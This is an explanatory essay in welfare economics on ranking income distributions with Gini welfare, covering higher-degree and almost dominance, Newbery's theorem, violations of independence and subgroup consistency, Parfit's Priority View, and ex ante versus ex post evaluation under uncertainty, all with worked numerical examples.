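*A Theory for Ranking Distribution Functions* (Aaberge, Havnes and Mogstad, 2014) gives a simple interpretation of third-degree dominance. The running area up to u equals u²/2 times the Gini welfare of the poorest share u, treated as a society of its own. One distribution therefore third-degree dominates another if Gini welfare is at least as high among every poorest share, such as the poorest tenth or the poorest half, and higher for some. These shares include the whole population, so a dominating distribution never has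 a lower Gini welfare, even if the Lorenz curves cross. Muliere also reports that the expected lowest outcome from any number of random draws, two or more, is at least as high in the dominating distribution.

Neither A nor B third-degree dominates the other, because A does better with two draws and B with three. Among the poorest two thirds, Gini welfare is 20.5 in A and 22.5 in B. It is higher in B for every poorest share up to about 81% of the population, and higher in A above that.

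Third-degree dominance rests on the rank-based principle of Mehran and Kakwani, under which a transfer across a given difference in rank should be worth more when it occurs lower in the distribution. Aaberge and colleagues show that one distribution third-degree dominates another exactly when all rank-dependent criteria that satisfy this principle rank the first higher. In a society of three, the principle requires r to be at least 1. Someone with an r of 1.1 and someone with an r of 2 both accept it, but the first prefers A and the second prefers B.

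### When the curves cross once

If two generalized Lorenz curves cross only once, comparing Gini welfare is enough to test for third-degree dominance. Starting from the poorest, the cumulative area under the initially higher curve exceeds that under the other by an amount that grows until the crossing and then shrinks. If the difference is still positive at the top of the distribution, where each area equals half of Gini welfare, it was positive throughout. This reasoning underlies the result in Zoli (1999), *Intersecting generalized Lorenz curves and the Gini index*, that the Gini is decisive for a single crossing once one accepts the rank-based principle.

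A and B narrowly fail the test. If the richest person in B gives 2 to the middle person, the distribution becomes (20, 32, 68), and its Gini welfare is 29.33, the same as A's. The new distribution is ahead of A at the bottom and no longer behind at the end, so it third-degree dominates A, and no one who accepts the principle can prefer A to it.

Accepting the principle also means accepting the change from A to (20, 32, 68), in which the middle person gives 10 to the poorest and 10 to the richest. The first gift reduces inequality, the second increases it, and the Gini coefficient does not change. Zoli (2002), in *Inverse stochastic dominance, inequality measurement and Gini indices*, uses such pairs of transfers from a single donor to characterize third-degree dominance. When means are equal, one distribution third-degree dominates another exactly when a finite number of these pairs and ordinary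 Pigou–Dalton transfers turns the second into the first.

Someone could reasonably dislike this pair of transfers, since the middle person falls from 52 to 32, almost to the level of the poorest, and half of that loss goes to the richest person. Under the rank-based principle, the transfers are an improvement because the poorest person's gain is lower in the ranking. An observer who worries more about a rich elite moving away from everyone else would reject the principle.

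### Adding up from the top

Aaberge and colleagues build a second sequence of criteria for that observer. They call the criteria described so far upward dominance, because the areas accumulate from the bottom. Third-degree downward dominance compares the area under the generalized Lorenz curve to the right of each rank:

$$\int_u^1 GL(p)\,dp \quad \text{for every } u \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Third-degree downward dominance corresponds to the opposite principle, that a transfer across a given difference in rank is worth more when it occurs higher in the distribution. In a society of three people, this principle implies that r is at most 1. A is better than B whenever r is below 1.2, so everyone who accepts the principle prefers A, and A third-degree downward dominates B.

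The upward sequence also ranks the pair at the next degree, but in the opposite order. B fourth-degree upward dominates A, and it scores higher for every ν from 3 upwards. Some scores that favour transfers lower down still rank A first. One example puts 99% of its weight on Gini welfare and 1% on the average lowest of four draws, which gives such transfers only slightly more value.

One raises the degree in each direction until a ranking appears, then decides whether to accept the value judgement that this degree requires. As the degree increases without limit, upward dominance comes to depend only on the lowest income, and downward dominance only on the mean. Even at low degrees, a distribution cannot upward dominate one with a higher lowest income, or downward dominate one with a higher mean.

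These requirements help to explain what Aaberge and colleagues found when they applied the method to British household incomes. They compared all 91 pairs of years from 1994–2001 and 2005–2010. Second-order dominance ranked 45 of them. Third-degree upward dominance ranked few more, while third-degree downward dominance ranked all but one of the remaining pairs. Mean incomes grew for most of the period, which favours the later year in any downward comparison. The upward criterion can fail because of a few very low incomes, which surveys often measure badly.

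So the downward criterion's success at ranking pairs is no reason to adopt its value judgement, which conflicts with the common belief that transfers do more good among the poor. The result still matters for users of Gini welfare, because anyone who values transfers equally at all ranks, or values transfers at higher ranks more, can rely on nearly all of these rankings.

At the third degree, both sequences can also fail to rank distributions whose Lorenz curves cross. *Weak orderings for intersecting Lorenz curves* shows that if two distributions have the same Gini coefficient and their Lorenz curves cross an even number of times, adding up areas under the curves from either end gives no ranking. With two crossings, one curve is higher at both ends and lower in the middle, and the areas between the curves cancel out. The cumulative area under that curve is larger at first, but it becomes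 smaller before the second crossing when added from the bottom, and before the first crossing when added from the top. Multiple crossings are very rare in practice, though the American tax reform of 1986 produced a double crossing.

A welfare experiment in Connecticut is a real example of the conflict between A and B. The state randomly assigned 2,396 welfare recipients to a new programme, Jobs First, and 4,803 to the existing one, Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC). Jobs First let people keep their full benefits while they earned less than the federal poverty line, but imposed a 21-month time limit. Aaberge and colleagues compared participants' incomes over the next four years and found that the two distributions cross.

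Jobs First third-degree downward dominates AFDC, and Gini welfare is 10.9% higher under Jobs First. Upward dominance does not rank the two programs until the ninth degree, where AFDC dominates. The corresponding member of the extended Gini family, with ν = 8, is the average lowest income among eight randomly drawn participants. This measure is 14.4% higher under AFDC. It gives a person at the fifth percentile 89 times the weight of a person at the median, compared with 1.9 times for Gini welfare.

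AFDC is guaranteed to rank higher only if the poorest are given strong priority. Someone with a more moderate priority might also prefer AFDC, because the ninth degree is the point at which a whole family of criteria ranks it higher, and some individual criteria may do so earlier. For A and B, the ranking reverses at ν = 2.24, although upward dominance appears only at the fourth degree, which corresponds to ν = 3.

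### Almost dominance

Another approach tolerates small violations of dominance. Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy introduced almost stochastic dominance in 2002, and Buhong Zheng extended the idea to Lorenz curves in 2018. Song and Sun (2025), in *Almost Dominance*, measure the violation with a coefficient c:

$$c = \frac{\text{area where the first Lorenz curve is below the second}}{\text{total area between the two curves}}$$

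If c is 0, the first distribution Lorenz dominates the second. If c is positive but below one half, the first almost dominates, with a violation of size c. For A against B, c is 0.81/(0.81 + 1.03), or 0.44.

The coefficient c is below one half exactly when the first distribution has the lower Gini, because the Gini depends on the total area under the Lorenz curve. Almost Lorenz dominance therefore never contradicts the Gini's ranking. It measures how robust that ranking is to different weights. Zheng considered indices that average the gap between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal with weights that may vary by rank. He proved that they all rank the two distributions as the Gini does if the largest weight is at most 1/c − 1 times the smallest. For A and B that limit is only 1.275, so the Gini's ranking of A above B is fragile.

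Song and Sun also define a version for welfare, which applies the same ratio to the curves that third-degree upward dominance compares. They applied it to the British income data, comparing each year from 1998 to 2001 with each year from 1994 to 1997. In all 16 comparisons the later year came very close to dominating. The largest coefficient was 0.009, for 1999 against 1997, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.07. Incomes were more equal in 1997 than in any of the four later years, but those years came close to dominating because their average incomes were higher.

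The coefficient can be small even when the poorest suffer a serious loss. By the same third-degree measure, (0, 100) almost dominates (1, 1) with a coefficient of 0.013, although half the population has nothing. The coefficient is small because the richer person gains 99 while the poorer person loses 1. Anyone using almost dominance should therefore check where in the distribution the violation occurs as well as how large it is.

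The British figures also contain a pair of years that dominance cannot rank. Song and Sun report each year's mean income and a welfare measure that uses the preference function P(t) = t³ − 3t² + 3t, which equals 1 − (1 − t)³. Its slope, 3(1 − t)², is the weight on the person at rank t, so the measure is the extended Gini with ν = 3, not standard Gini welfare.

| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
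|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean income | 22,625 | 23,927 | 24,276 | 27,607 | 28,253 |
| Extended Gini welfare (ν = 3) | 13,165 | 13,596 | 13,575 | 15,645 | 15,940 |

From 1998 to 1999 the mean rose by 1.5%, while the average lowest income among three random draws fell by 0.2%. The 1998 distribution cannot second-order dominate the 1999 one, because its mean is lower. The 1999 distribution cannot dominate either, because every member of the extended family with ν above 1 would then have risen, including the three-draw average. Standard Gini welfare penalises inequality less than the three-draw average in the table, so it could have risen or fallen between the two years.

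## Where Gini welfare and expected utility part

Ranking distributions by Gini welfare can conflict with ranking them by the average of a utility function u. A particular u may put two distributions in the opposite order, which is unsurprising, since two utility functions can also disagree with each other. A stronger result is that no u gives the same ranking as Gini welfare for all distributions. This matters morally because anyone who uses Gini welfare must sometimes let the incomes of people unaffected by the choice determine which option is better.

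### Utility functions that rank A and B

With u(x) = log x, ranking by average utility is the same as ranking by the product of incomes. The product is 30,160 for A and 42,000 for B, so logarithmic utility ranks B above A, the reverse of the Gini welfare ranking. The representative incomes under logarithmic utility are 31.1 for A and 34.8 for B.

Every inequality-averse function in the family Atkinson used, which consists of the logarithm and powers of income, also ranks B above A.

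A quadratic function such as x − x²/200 ranks A above B, as the Gini does. When two distributions have the same mean, a concave quadratic gives the higher rank to the one whose incomes have smaller squared deviations from that mean. The squared deviations add up to 1,368 for A and 1,400 for B.

The quadratic function and Gini welfare don't always agree. In (20, 31, 69), which differs from B by a transfer of one unit, the squared deviations add up to 1,322. The quadratic function therefore ranks this distribution above A, although its Gini welfare is 29.11, compared with 29.33 for A. The rankings can differ because the quadratic function values a small transfer in proportion to the income gap between giver and receiver, while Gini welfare values it by the number of ranks between them.

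### Newbery's theorem

Newbery (1970) proved in *A theorem on the measurement of inequality* that no function u, however complicated, has an average that ranks all distributions with the same mean in the same order as the Gini coefficient.

A proof for three people needs only one kind of change. Take incomes x₁ < x₂ < x₃, and move two units from the middle person, giving one to the poorest and one to the richest. The Gini weights are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1, so the effect on W is proportional to 5 − 6 + 1 = 0. The mean stays the same too. If average utility gives the Gini's ranking, it must also stay the same, which for small changes means

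$$u'(x_1) - 2u'(x_2) + u'(x_3) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } x_1 < x_2 < x_3$$

If x₁ and x₃ are fixed and x₂ varies, the slope u′(x₂) must equal the average of two fixed numbers, so it is constant between x₁ and x₃. Since x₁ and x₃ could be any two incomes, the slope is constant everywhere and u is a straight line. The average of u then depends only on mean income, so u would rank A, B and (40, 40, 40) equally. The Gini coefficient ranks them differently, so no u can match it.

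The proof holds even if u is not differentiable. Taking a fixed amount from the middle person must lower u equally at every income level, and the only increasing functions with this property are straight lines. In a larger population, the argument applies to any three people with consecutive ranks.

With two people and a fixed mean, Gini welfare and average utility under any strictly concave u both rank the distribution with the smaller gap higher. When means can differ, the rankings can conflict even with two people. The Gini weights are then 3 : 1, so W stays unchanged if the richer person loses three units for each unit the poorer person gains. For small changes of this kind, average utility also stays unchanged only if u′(x₁) is three times u′(x₂). If this held for every x₁ < x₂, then fixing x₁ would make u′ constant at all higher incomes, yet u′ would also have to fall by a factor of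 three between any two of those incomes, so no strictly concave u can satisfy the condition.

Moving one unit from the middle person to each of the other two leaves Gini welfare unchanged in both A and B, but raises logarithmic utility in A and lowers it in B. In A, where the middle person is almost as rich as the richest, the change gives (11, 50, 59) and raises the product of incomes from 30,160 to 32,450. In B, where the middle person is much closer to the poorest, it gives (21, 28, 71) and lowers the product from 42,000 to 41,748. Many people would favour the change in A and oppose it in B, at least when the outcome is money.

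The theorem assumes that utility depends only on a person's own income. *Social welfare and the Gini coefficient revisited* (1985) extends Newbery's negative result, but also obtains positive results by letting utility depend on a person's position in the distribution or on their deprivation relative to others. For example, average utility equals Gini welfare if each person's utility is their income minus their average shortfall from everyone in the society, including themselves. Welfare is again a sum over people, but calculating each person's contribution now requires knowing everyone else's income.

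### The independence axiom

Most common inequality measures fit the expected-utility framework, and Giovagnoli and Wynn call the Gini index a prominent exception. It is an exception because it violates the independence axiom. Suppose F and G are two possible distributions for one group, H is the distribution in another group, and a is the first group's share of the combined population. The axiom requires that

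$$F \succeq G \iff aF + (1-a)H \succeq aG + (1-a)H$$

For populations, a mixture is two groups combined. The axiom therefore means that a group whose incomes are the same under both options cannot affect which option ranks higher.

Expected utility satisfies the axiom because it is linear in population shares. If U(F) is the average of u in F, then

$$U(aF + (1-a)H) = a\,U(F) + (1-a)\,U(H)$$

The last term is the same whichever distribution the first group has, so it cancels from the comparison. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk, published in the 1940s, led to the converse result that any complete, transitive and continuous ranking that satisfies independence must order distributions by the average of some u. By Newbery's theorem, no such average gives the Gini welfare ranking, so Gini welfare must violate independence somewhere.

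Gini welfare is linear in something else. As long as everyone keeps their rank, it is a weighted sum of incomes, which is the property that Yaari's theory takes as basic. But it is quadratic in population shares. *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) starts from the fact that the Gini's measure of dispersion is an expected value over two independent draws from the same distribution, and generalises it by using more draws. With two draws, each group's share enters twice. Expanding the integral of (1 − F)² for a mixture gives

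$$W(aF + (1-a)H) = a\,W(F) + (1-a)\,W(H) - a(1-a)\int (F(x) - H(x))^2\,dx$$

The final term penalizes differences between the two groups' distributions. It is zero only when the distributions are the same, and it has no counterpart in expected utility.

Because of this penalty, merging two equally good societies can produce a worse one even though nobody's income changes. Gini welfare is 10 in a society where everyone has 10, and also 10 in one where half the people have 5 and half have 25. If the two societies are equally large, the combined society has a Gini welfare of 8.75. Under expected utility, merging two equally good societies always produces one that is just as good.

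Aaberge derived the Gini coefficient from two conditions that he also calls independence. This doesn't contradict the above, because his conditions concern mixing Lorenz curves, which is different from combining populations. Consider a country where everyone has 4 and an equally large one where everyone has 20. Both have the diagonal as their Lorenz curve, so averaging the two curves in any direction gives the diagonal again. But the combined population has a Gini coefficient of 1/3 rather than 0.

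Wei (2026), in *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism*, reports a gap in Aaberge's proof. The proof relies on two theorems about what each condition implies by itself, and both have counterexamples. The counterexample for the condition on vertical averages weights the height of the Lorenz curve at rank p by 1/p. The weights near the bottom add up to infinity, but the score stays finite because the curve's height at p is never more than p. The resulting ranking satisfies the vertical condition but doesn't have the form Aaberge's theorem requires. Wei gives a new proof that only the Gini satisfies both conditions, so Aaberge's main conclusion stands.

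### How an added group reverses a ranking

Suppose one policy leaves everyone in a group with 4, and another leaves half with 2 and half with 9. Gini welfare is 4 under the first policy. Under the second, the poorer half has a weight of 3/4 and the richer half 1/4, so Gini welfare is 1.5 + 2.25 = 3.75, and the equal distribution ranks higher. Now suppose the population also includes an equally large group of people who have 20 under either policy.

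| | Mean | Δ/2 | Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Half have 2, half have 9 | 5.5 | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| Everyone has 4, plus an equal group at 20 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Half have 2, half have 9, plus an equal group at 20 | 12.75 | 4.06 | 8.69 |

The unequal distribution now ranks higher. For the group alone, choosing it raises the mean by 1.5 but Δ/2 by 1.75. In the larger society, it creates inequality within the group but also narrows the average gap between the group and the people at 20 from 16 to 14.5. These effects nearly cancel, so Δ/2 rises by only 0.06, while the mean rises by 0.75.

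The rank weights also show this. Compared with everyone having 4, the unequal distribution leaves half the group with 2 less and the other half with 5 more. It is better if the losers' weight is less than 2.5 times the winners' weight. When the group is alone, the losers' weight is 3 times the winners', so the equal distribution is better. Adding the richer group moves everyone in the original group into the lower half of the population, which reduces the ratio to 1.4 and makes the unequal distribution better.

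The richer people's exact income doesn't affect this comparison as long as it is at least 9. If the original group has twelve members, adding just one person with 20 makes the two options equally good, and adding a second makes the unequal option better.

No utility function can produce this reversal, because the people at 20 add the same amount to both averages. Which option ranks higher does depend on the utility function. Logarithmic utility always ranks the unequal option first, since 2 × 9 is more than 4 × 4, while u(x) = −1/x always ranks the equal option first.

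People poorer than everyone in the group, by contrast, never reverse the group's ranking. This leads to an odd pattern in how Gini welfare treats inequality within different parts of society. For a group that makes up a share a of the population, with everyone else richer, Gini welfare ranks the group's possible distributions by

$$\mu - \frac{a}{4 - 2a}\,\Delta$$

where μ and Δ are the group's own mean and mean difference. The dispersion weight is 1/2 when the group is the whole society, 1/6 when it is half, and about 0.03 when it is a tenth. If everyone else is poorer, the weight stays at 1/2 whatever the group's size.

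In a choice that affects only the poorest tenth of a country, Gini welfare comes close to comparing mean incomes. The weight is 2 for the poorest person and 1.8 for the person at the tenth percentile, a small difference even if one is starving and the other is merely poor. Within the richest tenth, the weight falls from 0.2 to 0, so an extra dollar for the least rich member counts many times as much as one for the richest members. Someone whose main concern is destitution will think relative weights should vary more among the poorest than among the richest.

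Even a single extra person can reverse the ranking of A and B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The three people alone | 29.33 | 28.89 |
| With a fourth person who has 25 | 25.56 | 26.56 |
| With a fourth person who has 55 | 34.56 | 32.81 |

Two transfers turn B into A: a harmful one from the poorest to the middle person, and a beneficial one from the richest to the middle person. Adding someone with 25, who ranks between the poorest and the middle person, makes the harmful transfer cross two ranks and doubles its effect relative to the beneficial one. Adding someone with 55, who ranks between the middle and the richest person, doubles the relative effect of the beneficial transfer instead.

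### Judging a region apart from the country

Now suppose the group is a province where half the people have 2 and half have 9, and its government introduces a reform that leaves everyone with 4. Gini welfare in the province rises from 3.75 to 4. Everyone in the rest of the country still has 20, but national Gini welfare falls from 8.69 to 8. A provincial minister and a national minister who both use Gini welfare would disagree about whether the reform was a success.

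In *Subgroup Consistent Poverty Indices*, Foster and Shorrocks (1991) called the property that rules out such conflicts for poverty measures subgroup consistency. If poverty falls in one subgroup and stays the same outside it, overall poverty should fall. Similarly, if welfare rises in one group and stays the same elsewhere, with group sizes fixed, overall welfare should rise. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes the condition as natural for anyone who follows both the states of a country and the country as a whole, because without it the figures can show contradictory trends.

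Expected utility satisfies the condition because the national average is a weighted average of the regional ones. Gini welfare doesn't, so regional results are an unreliable guide to national ones. The same difficulty arises when a government chooses who should receive a treatment. Kitagawa and Tetenov note that the best choice for one group can depend on what other groups receive.

The Gini coefficient has the same problem as a measure of inequality. Suppose a region of three people moves from B to A, while one person in another region has 25 throughout. Inequality in the first region falls from 0.278 to 0.267, and each region's mean income stays the same, but the national Gini coefficient rises from 0.267 to 0.295. Chakravarty and Sarkar (2020), in *A Paradox for Inequality Indices*, compare a paradox of the Gini and Bonferroni indices to Simpson's paradox in statistics, in which a trend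 within every group can reverse in the combined data. They also give general methods for constructing examples in populations of any size.

The source of the trouble appears when we try to split the Gini coefficient into inequality within groups and inequality between them. Komarova (2026) explains in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* that only a few measures split exactly under standard axioms. The mean log deviation (the log of the mean minus the mean of the logs) is the only one that does so with population shares as weights, and the Theil index is the only one with income shares as weights.

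The usual split of the Gini into inequality within groups and inequality between group means has a third part whenever the groups' income ranges overlap. Suppose the people in A with 10 and 58 form one group and the person with 52 forms another. A's coefficient of 0.267 is then the sum of 0.133 within groups, 0.100 between group means and 0.033 for overlap. The overlap part arises because the person with 58 is richer than the person with 52, even though the first group has the lower mean. If the person with 58 is alone instead, the ranges don't overlap and the third part disappears.

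Economists have disagreed about how to interpret this term. In Komarova's account, Mookherjee and Shorrocks concluded in 1982 that it resists economic interpretation, while Lambert and Decoster argued in 2005 that it reflects the Gini's sensitivity to overlap, not a defect in the formula. The second view fits better with what the Gini measures. The Gini compares every person with every other, including people in different groups, and those comparisons can't be made from each group's mean and internal inequality alone.

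Heikkuri and Schief (2026), in *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient*, split the Gini into within-group and between-group terms that add up to it exactly, with no third term. Theirs is the only split that satisfies their axioms. It is useful for describing inequality, but it cannot make the Gini subgroup consistent. In the example with B and A, the overall Gini rises although neither region becomes more unequal and neither regional mean changes, so at least one of the two terms must rise in any exact split.

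### The case for separability

Independence is a form of separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice should not influence which option is better. An isolated village using Gini welfare to choose between the two distributions in the earlier example would pick the one in which everyone has 4. Suppose the villagers then discover an equally large village across the ocean, where everyone will have 20 whatever they decide. If they count both villages and still use Gini welfare, they must now reduce half of their own people from 4 to 2 so that the other half can have 9. It is hard to see why learning about people the choice doesn't affect should justify halving what the poorest have.

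Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) provides a moral theory that avoids this. On his Priority View, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are in absolute terms. He compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Likewise, a benefit to someone badly off would matter just as much if nobody were better off.

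One can express the Priority View as an average of a concave function of well-being. Parfit's units are equal benefits, so the concavity is in addition to the familiar point that a dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one. He describes the concavity as the diminishing marginal moral importance of well-being. Since the score is an average, the village's decision stays the same after the discovery.

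The Priority View also avoids having to decide whose outcomes to include. Parfit observes that if inequality is bad in itself, it seems natural to count everyone who ever lives, including Inca peasants and Stone Age hunter-gatherers. With Gini welfare, past people would not affect a choice as long as they were poorer than everyone it affects, but rich people in the future could change which option ranks higher. A government might then need to forecast incomes in 2300 to choose between two distributions today, even if the choice affected no one alive then.

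An egalitarian could count only the members of one community. Parfit thinks this would suggest that the real objection is to social injustice rather than inequality itself. That position is reasonable, but a distribution function contains no information about injustice. The egalitarian must also decide who belongs to the community, and changing that decision can reverse the ranking.

### The case that inequality cannot be separable

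Egalitarians can reply that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. The people at 20 keep the same income, but the choice changes how much more they have than everyone else. If inequality is a relation between people, that change is one of the choice's effects. Calling them unaffected assumes that only each person's own level matters, which egalitarians deny.

They can also point to cases in which separability seems wrong. Suppose two people will have either 10 each, or 5 and 24. If the only other two people in society have 10 each, the first option makes everyone equal and has higher Gini welfare, at 10 against 8.69. If the other two have 5 and 24, society is unequal either way, and the second option, which has the higher mean, has higher Gini welfare, at 9.75 against 8.69. It seems reasonable to give up some income for complete equality, but less when equality is out of reach. No average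 of u can produce both rankings, because the other two people's terms cancel when the options are compared.

The usual defence of independence is also weaker for populations than for lotteries. Someone comparing lotteries can argue that prizes they won't get should not matter, but in a population all the outcomes exist together.

Gini welfare fits Parfit's own examples quite well. He compares a society where everyone is at 150 with one where half are at 199 and half at 200, and another where half are at 101 and half at 200. He expects most people who value both equality and total benefits to rank the first society between the other two. Gini welfare ranks it there too, scoring the three societies 150, 199.25 and 125.75 respectively. He then asks how low the worse-off half could be, with the other half at 200, before such people would prefer everyone to be at 150. He thinks they may find this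 hard to answer when the worse-off half is between about 120 and 150. Gini welfare puts the point of indifference at 133.

Another of his examples, the Divided World, has two equally large populations on opposite sides of an ocean that nobody has crossed. In one state, half the world's people are at 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140. Many people prefer the second state, which also has higher Gini welfare (140 against 125). The Priority View can rank the second state higher too, depending on the weighting function. Logarithmic weighting gives the first state a representative level of 141.4, slightly above 140, but the steeper function −1/x gives it 133.3. Someone can therefore prefer the equal state without believing that inequality itself is bad.

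One way to reconcile the two sides is to include relations to others in each person's well-being, as the 1985 article on Newbery's theorem does with deprivation, and then add up well-being across people. This works when people know about the gaps and suffer from them, but in the Divided World they don't know about them. *Another Defence of the Priority View* rejects the idea that it is always bad for someone when people they don't know about become better off. An egalitarian who still objects to the inequality must say that it is bad without being bad for anyone, and must answer the levelling-down objection. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist that objection without seriously revising their view.

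The egalitarian reply is strong enough that we need not require separability, especially within a single country, where people share institutions and can see how others live. It gives less support to the particular way Gini welfare violates separability. Someone who cares about relations between people might well think that the presence of a rich group makes it worse to lower the poorest from 4 to 2, since they would fall even further behind. Under Gini welfare, the presence of that group makes the same loss acceptable in exchange for raising others to 9.

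## Gini welfare when outcomes are uncertain

Governments rarely know exactly which distribution a policy will produce. Suppose a policy could turn out in several ways, which economists call states, and each state has a known probability. There are then two ways to use Gini welfare. The ex ante approach works out each person's expected outcome and takes the Gini welfare of those expectations. The ex post approach works out Gini welfare in each state and averages the results. With x for the list of people's outcomes and E for the average over states,

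$$\text{ex ante} = W(E[x]), \qquad \text{ex post} = E[W(x)]$$

The choice between the ex ante and ex post approaches can determine which policy ranks higher. Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, imagine a country with two sectors of equal size. Without foreign trade, wages are $1,000 a month in both. With trade, wages in the first sector stay at $1,000, while those in the second rise to $1,500 if world demand is strong and fall to $600 if it is weak. If strong and weak demand are equally likely, expected wages under trade are $1,000 and $1,050. The Gini welfare of these expected wages is $1,012.50, compared with $1,000 without trade, so trade is better ex ante. But Gini welfare under trade is $1,125 when demand is strong and $700 when it is weak, which averages $912.50, so trade is worse ex post.

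### Shared fates and fair coins

*On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (Ben Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) gives three policies for two people that isolate the disagreement. A fair coin determines the state. From here on, the first number in a pair always belongs to the same person, even if that person is better off.

| | Heads | Tails | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
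| Shared fate | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fair coin | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Fixed winner | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A fair coin decides which of two people gets 1 and which gets 0. Before the toss, each person expects 1/2, and the Gini welfare of (1/2, 1/2) is 1/2. Gini welfare gives the poorer person a weight of 3/4 and the richer person 1/4, so after the toss it is 1/4, whichever way the coin lands.

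The ex ante approach ranks a shared fate and a fair coin toss equally, although the toss always leaves one person with everything and the other with nothing. Under the ex post approach, a fair coin toss is no better than a fixed winner, even though only the toss gives both people a chance.

Both approaches use the same overall mean, so they can only disagree about inequality. For any two people i and j, the ex ante approach averages the gap first and then ignores its sign, so one person's lead in one state can cancel the other's lead in another. The ex post approach ignores the sign in each state and then averages. Hence

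$$W(E[x]) - E[W(x)] = \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big(E|x_i - x_j| - \big|E[x_i - x_j]\big|\Big) \ge 0$$

The ex ante score is never lower, and it is higher exactly when there are two people, either of whom could end up better off than the other. If three people draw lots for the three places in B, each expects 40, so the ex ante score is 40. This is higher than the 29.33 for A with fixed places, even though the lots always produce B, whose Gini welfare is 28.89.

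Ex post Gini welfare needs only the distribution in each state. The ex ante version also needs to know who has which outcome in which state, and governments seldom know each person's chances. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, get around this by grouping people by their parents' income and treating the incomes within each group as its members' prospects. In their example, a fifth of people have rich parents, and 90% of these earn $2 while the rest earn $1. Among those with poor parents, 40% earn $2. Half of the whole population therefore earns $2, and its Gini welfare is 1.25. The group averages are $1.90 and $1.40, which have a Gini welfare of 1.42. If parents' income made no difference, both averages would be $1.50 and the score would rise to 1.50, although the overall distribution would be the same. (Wienand and colleagues use an exponential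 penalty for unequal prospects instead of the Gini.)

### Diamond's objection

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used a coin example to argue against a theorem in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. According to the theorem, society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, society does too, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is.

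*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes Diamond's example, in which a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Since the government is indifferent about who gets the good, the independence axiom requires it to be indifferent between these two options. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both citizens a fair chance.

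Ex post Gini welfare is open to the same objection. It violates the independence axiom when two populations are combined, but it satisfies the axiom for lotteries over distributions because it averages welfare over states. It scores the toss and the fixed winner equally. The ex ante approach ranks the toss higher, as Diamond does, scoring it 1/2 and the fixed winner 1/4.

Agreeing with Diamond can lead a government to choose a distribution it knows will be worse. Suppose it must choose between a coin toss that gives either (0, 10) or (10, 0) and a policy that gives (2, 10) for certain. The certain policy has a Gini welfare of 4, while the toss ends with 2.5 however the coin lands. Ex ante, however, the toss ranks higher, at 5 against 4. By choosing the toss, the government would leave the poorer person with 0 instead of 2 for the sake of a fair procedure.

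Applying the ex ante criterion again after the toss creates another difficulty. Once the coin has landed on heads and the good is about to go to the second person, expected outcomes are (0, 1) and the ex ante score has fallen to 1/4. Another toss would restore it to 1/2, so a government that kept reapplying the criterion would never hand over the good. A defender can reply that both people have already had their chance, but then the ranking has to depend on past chances as well as current ones.

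Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that giving moral value to artificial randomization leads to highly counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal side with Diamond and replace independence with two other conditions, both of which apply when society is indifferent between two lotteries. The first is that a one-third chance of one lottery and a two-thirds chance of the other must be as good as the reverse, and likewise for other odds. The second is that if some people strictly prefer one lottery while others strictly prefer the other, an even toss between the two must be better than either. Together with continuity and respect for unanimous preferences, these conditions make social welfare a quadratic function of people's expected utilities.

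Ex ante Gini welfare does not always meet these conditions, because it ranks a coin toss between two equally good outcomes above the outcomes themselves only if the toss could change who is ahead. For example, (5, 5) and (2, 14) both have a Gini welfare of 5, and the first person prefers (5, 5) while the second prefers (2, 14). A coin toss between them gives expected outcomes of (3.5, 9.5), which also have a Gini welfare of 5.

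The ex ante approach also gives compromises no advantage over lotteries. *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2011) presents an objection by Marc Fleurbaey. Two people can toss a coin for a good, or each can accept a lesser alternative that they value as much as an even chance of the good. A criterion based on expected utilities ranks the two options equally, although the toss guarantees inequality and the compromise avoids it. Fleurbaey instead finds, for each state, the utility level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it, then averages these levels over states. Ex post Gini welfare does the same with representative incomes, and equals 1/2 for the compromise (1/2, 1/2) and 1/4 for the toss.

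### Combining the two scores

Ben Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler's criterion is a weighted average of both approaches:

$$\alpha\,W(E[x]) + (1 - \alpha)\,E[W(x)], \quad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

A shared fate scores 1/2, a fair coin scores (1 + α)/4, and a fixed winner scores 1/4. The fair coin now ranks strictly between the other two, which matches what many people think about these cases. In the trade example, the combined score is 912.5 + 100α, so trade is better only if α is above 7/8.

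The criterion belongs to a family that Ben Porath and colleagues call min-of-means functionals, which take the lowest weighted average over a set of possible weightings. Gini welfare works this way. There are six ways to assign the weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 to the three people in A, and the lowest result, 29.33, comes from giving larger weights to poorer people. With uncertainty, the ex ante score is the lowest average when each person must keep the same weight in every state. The ex post score reassigns the weights in each state, so the largest always goes to whoever is worst off there.

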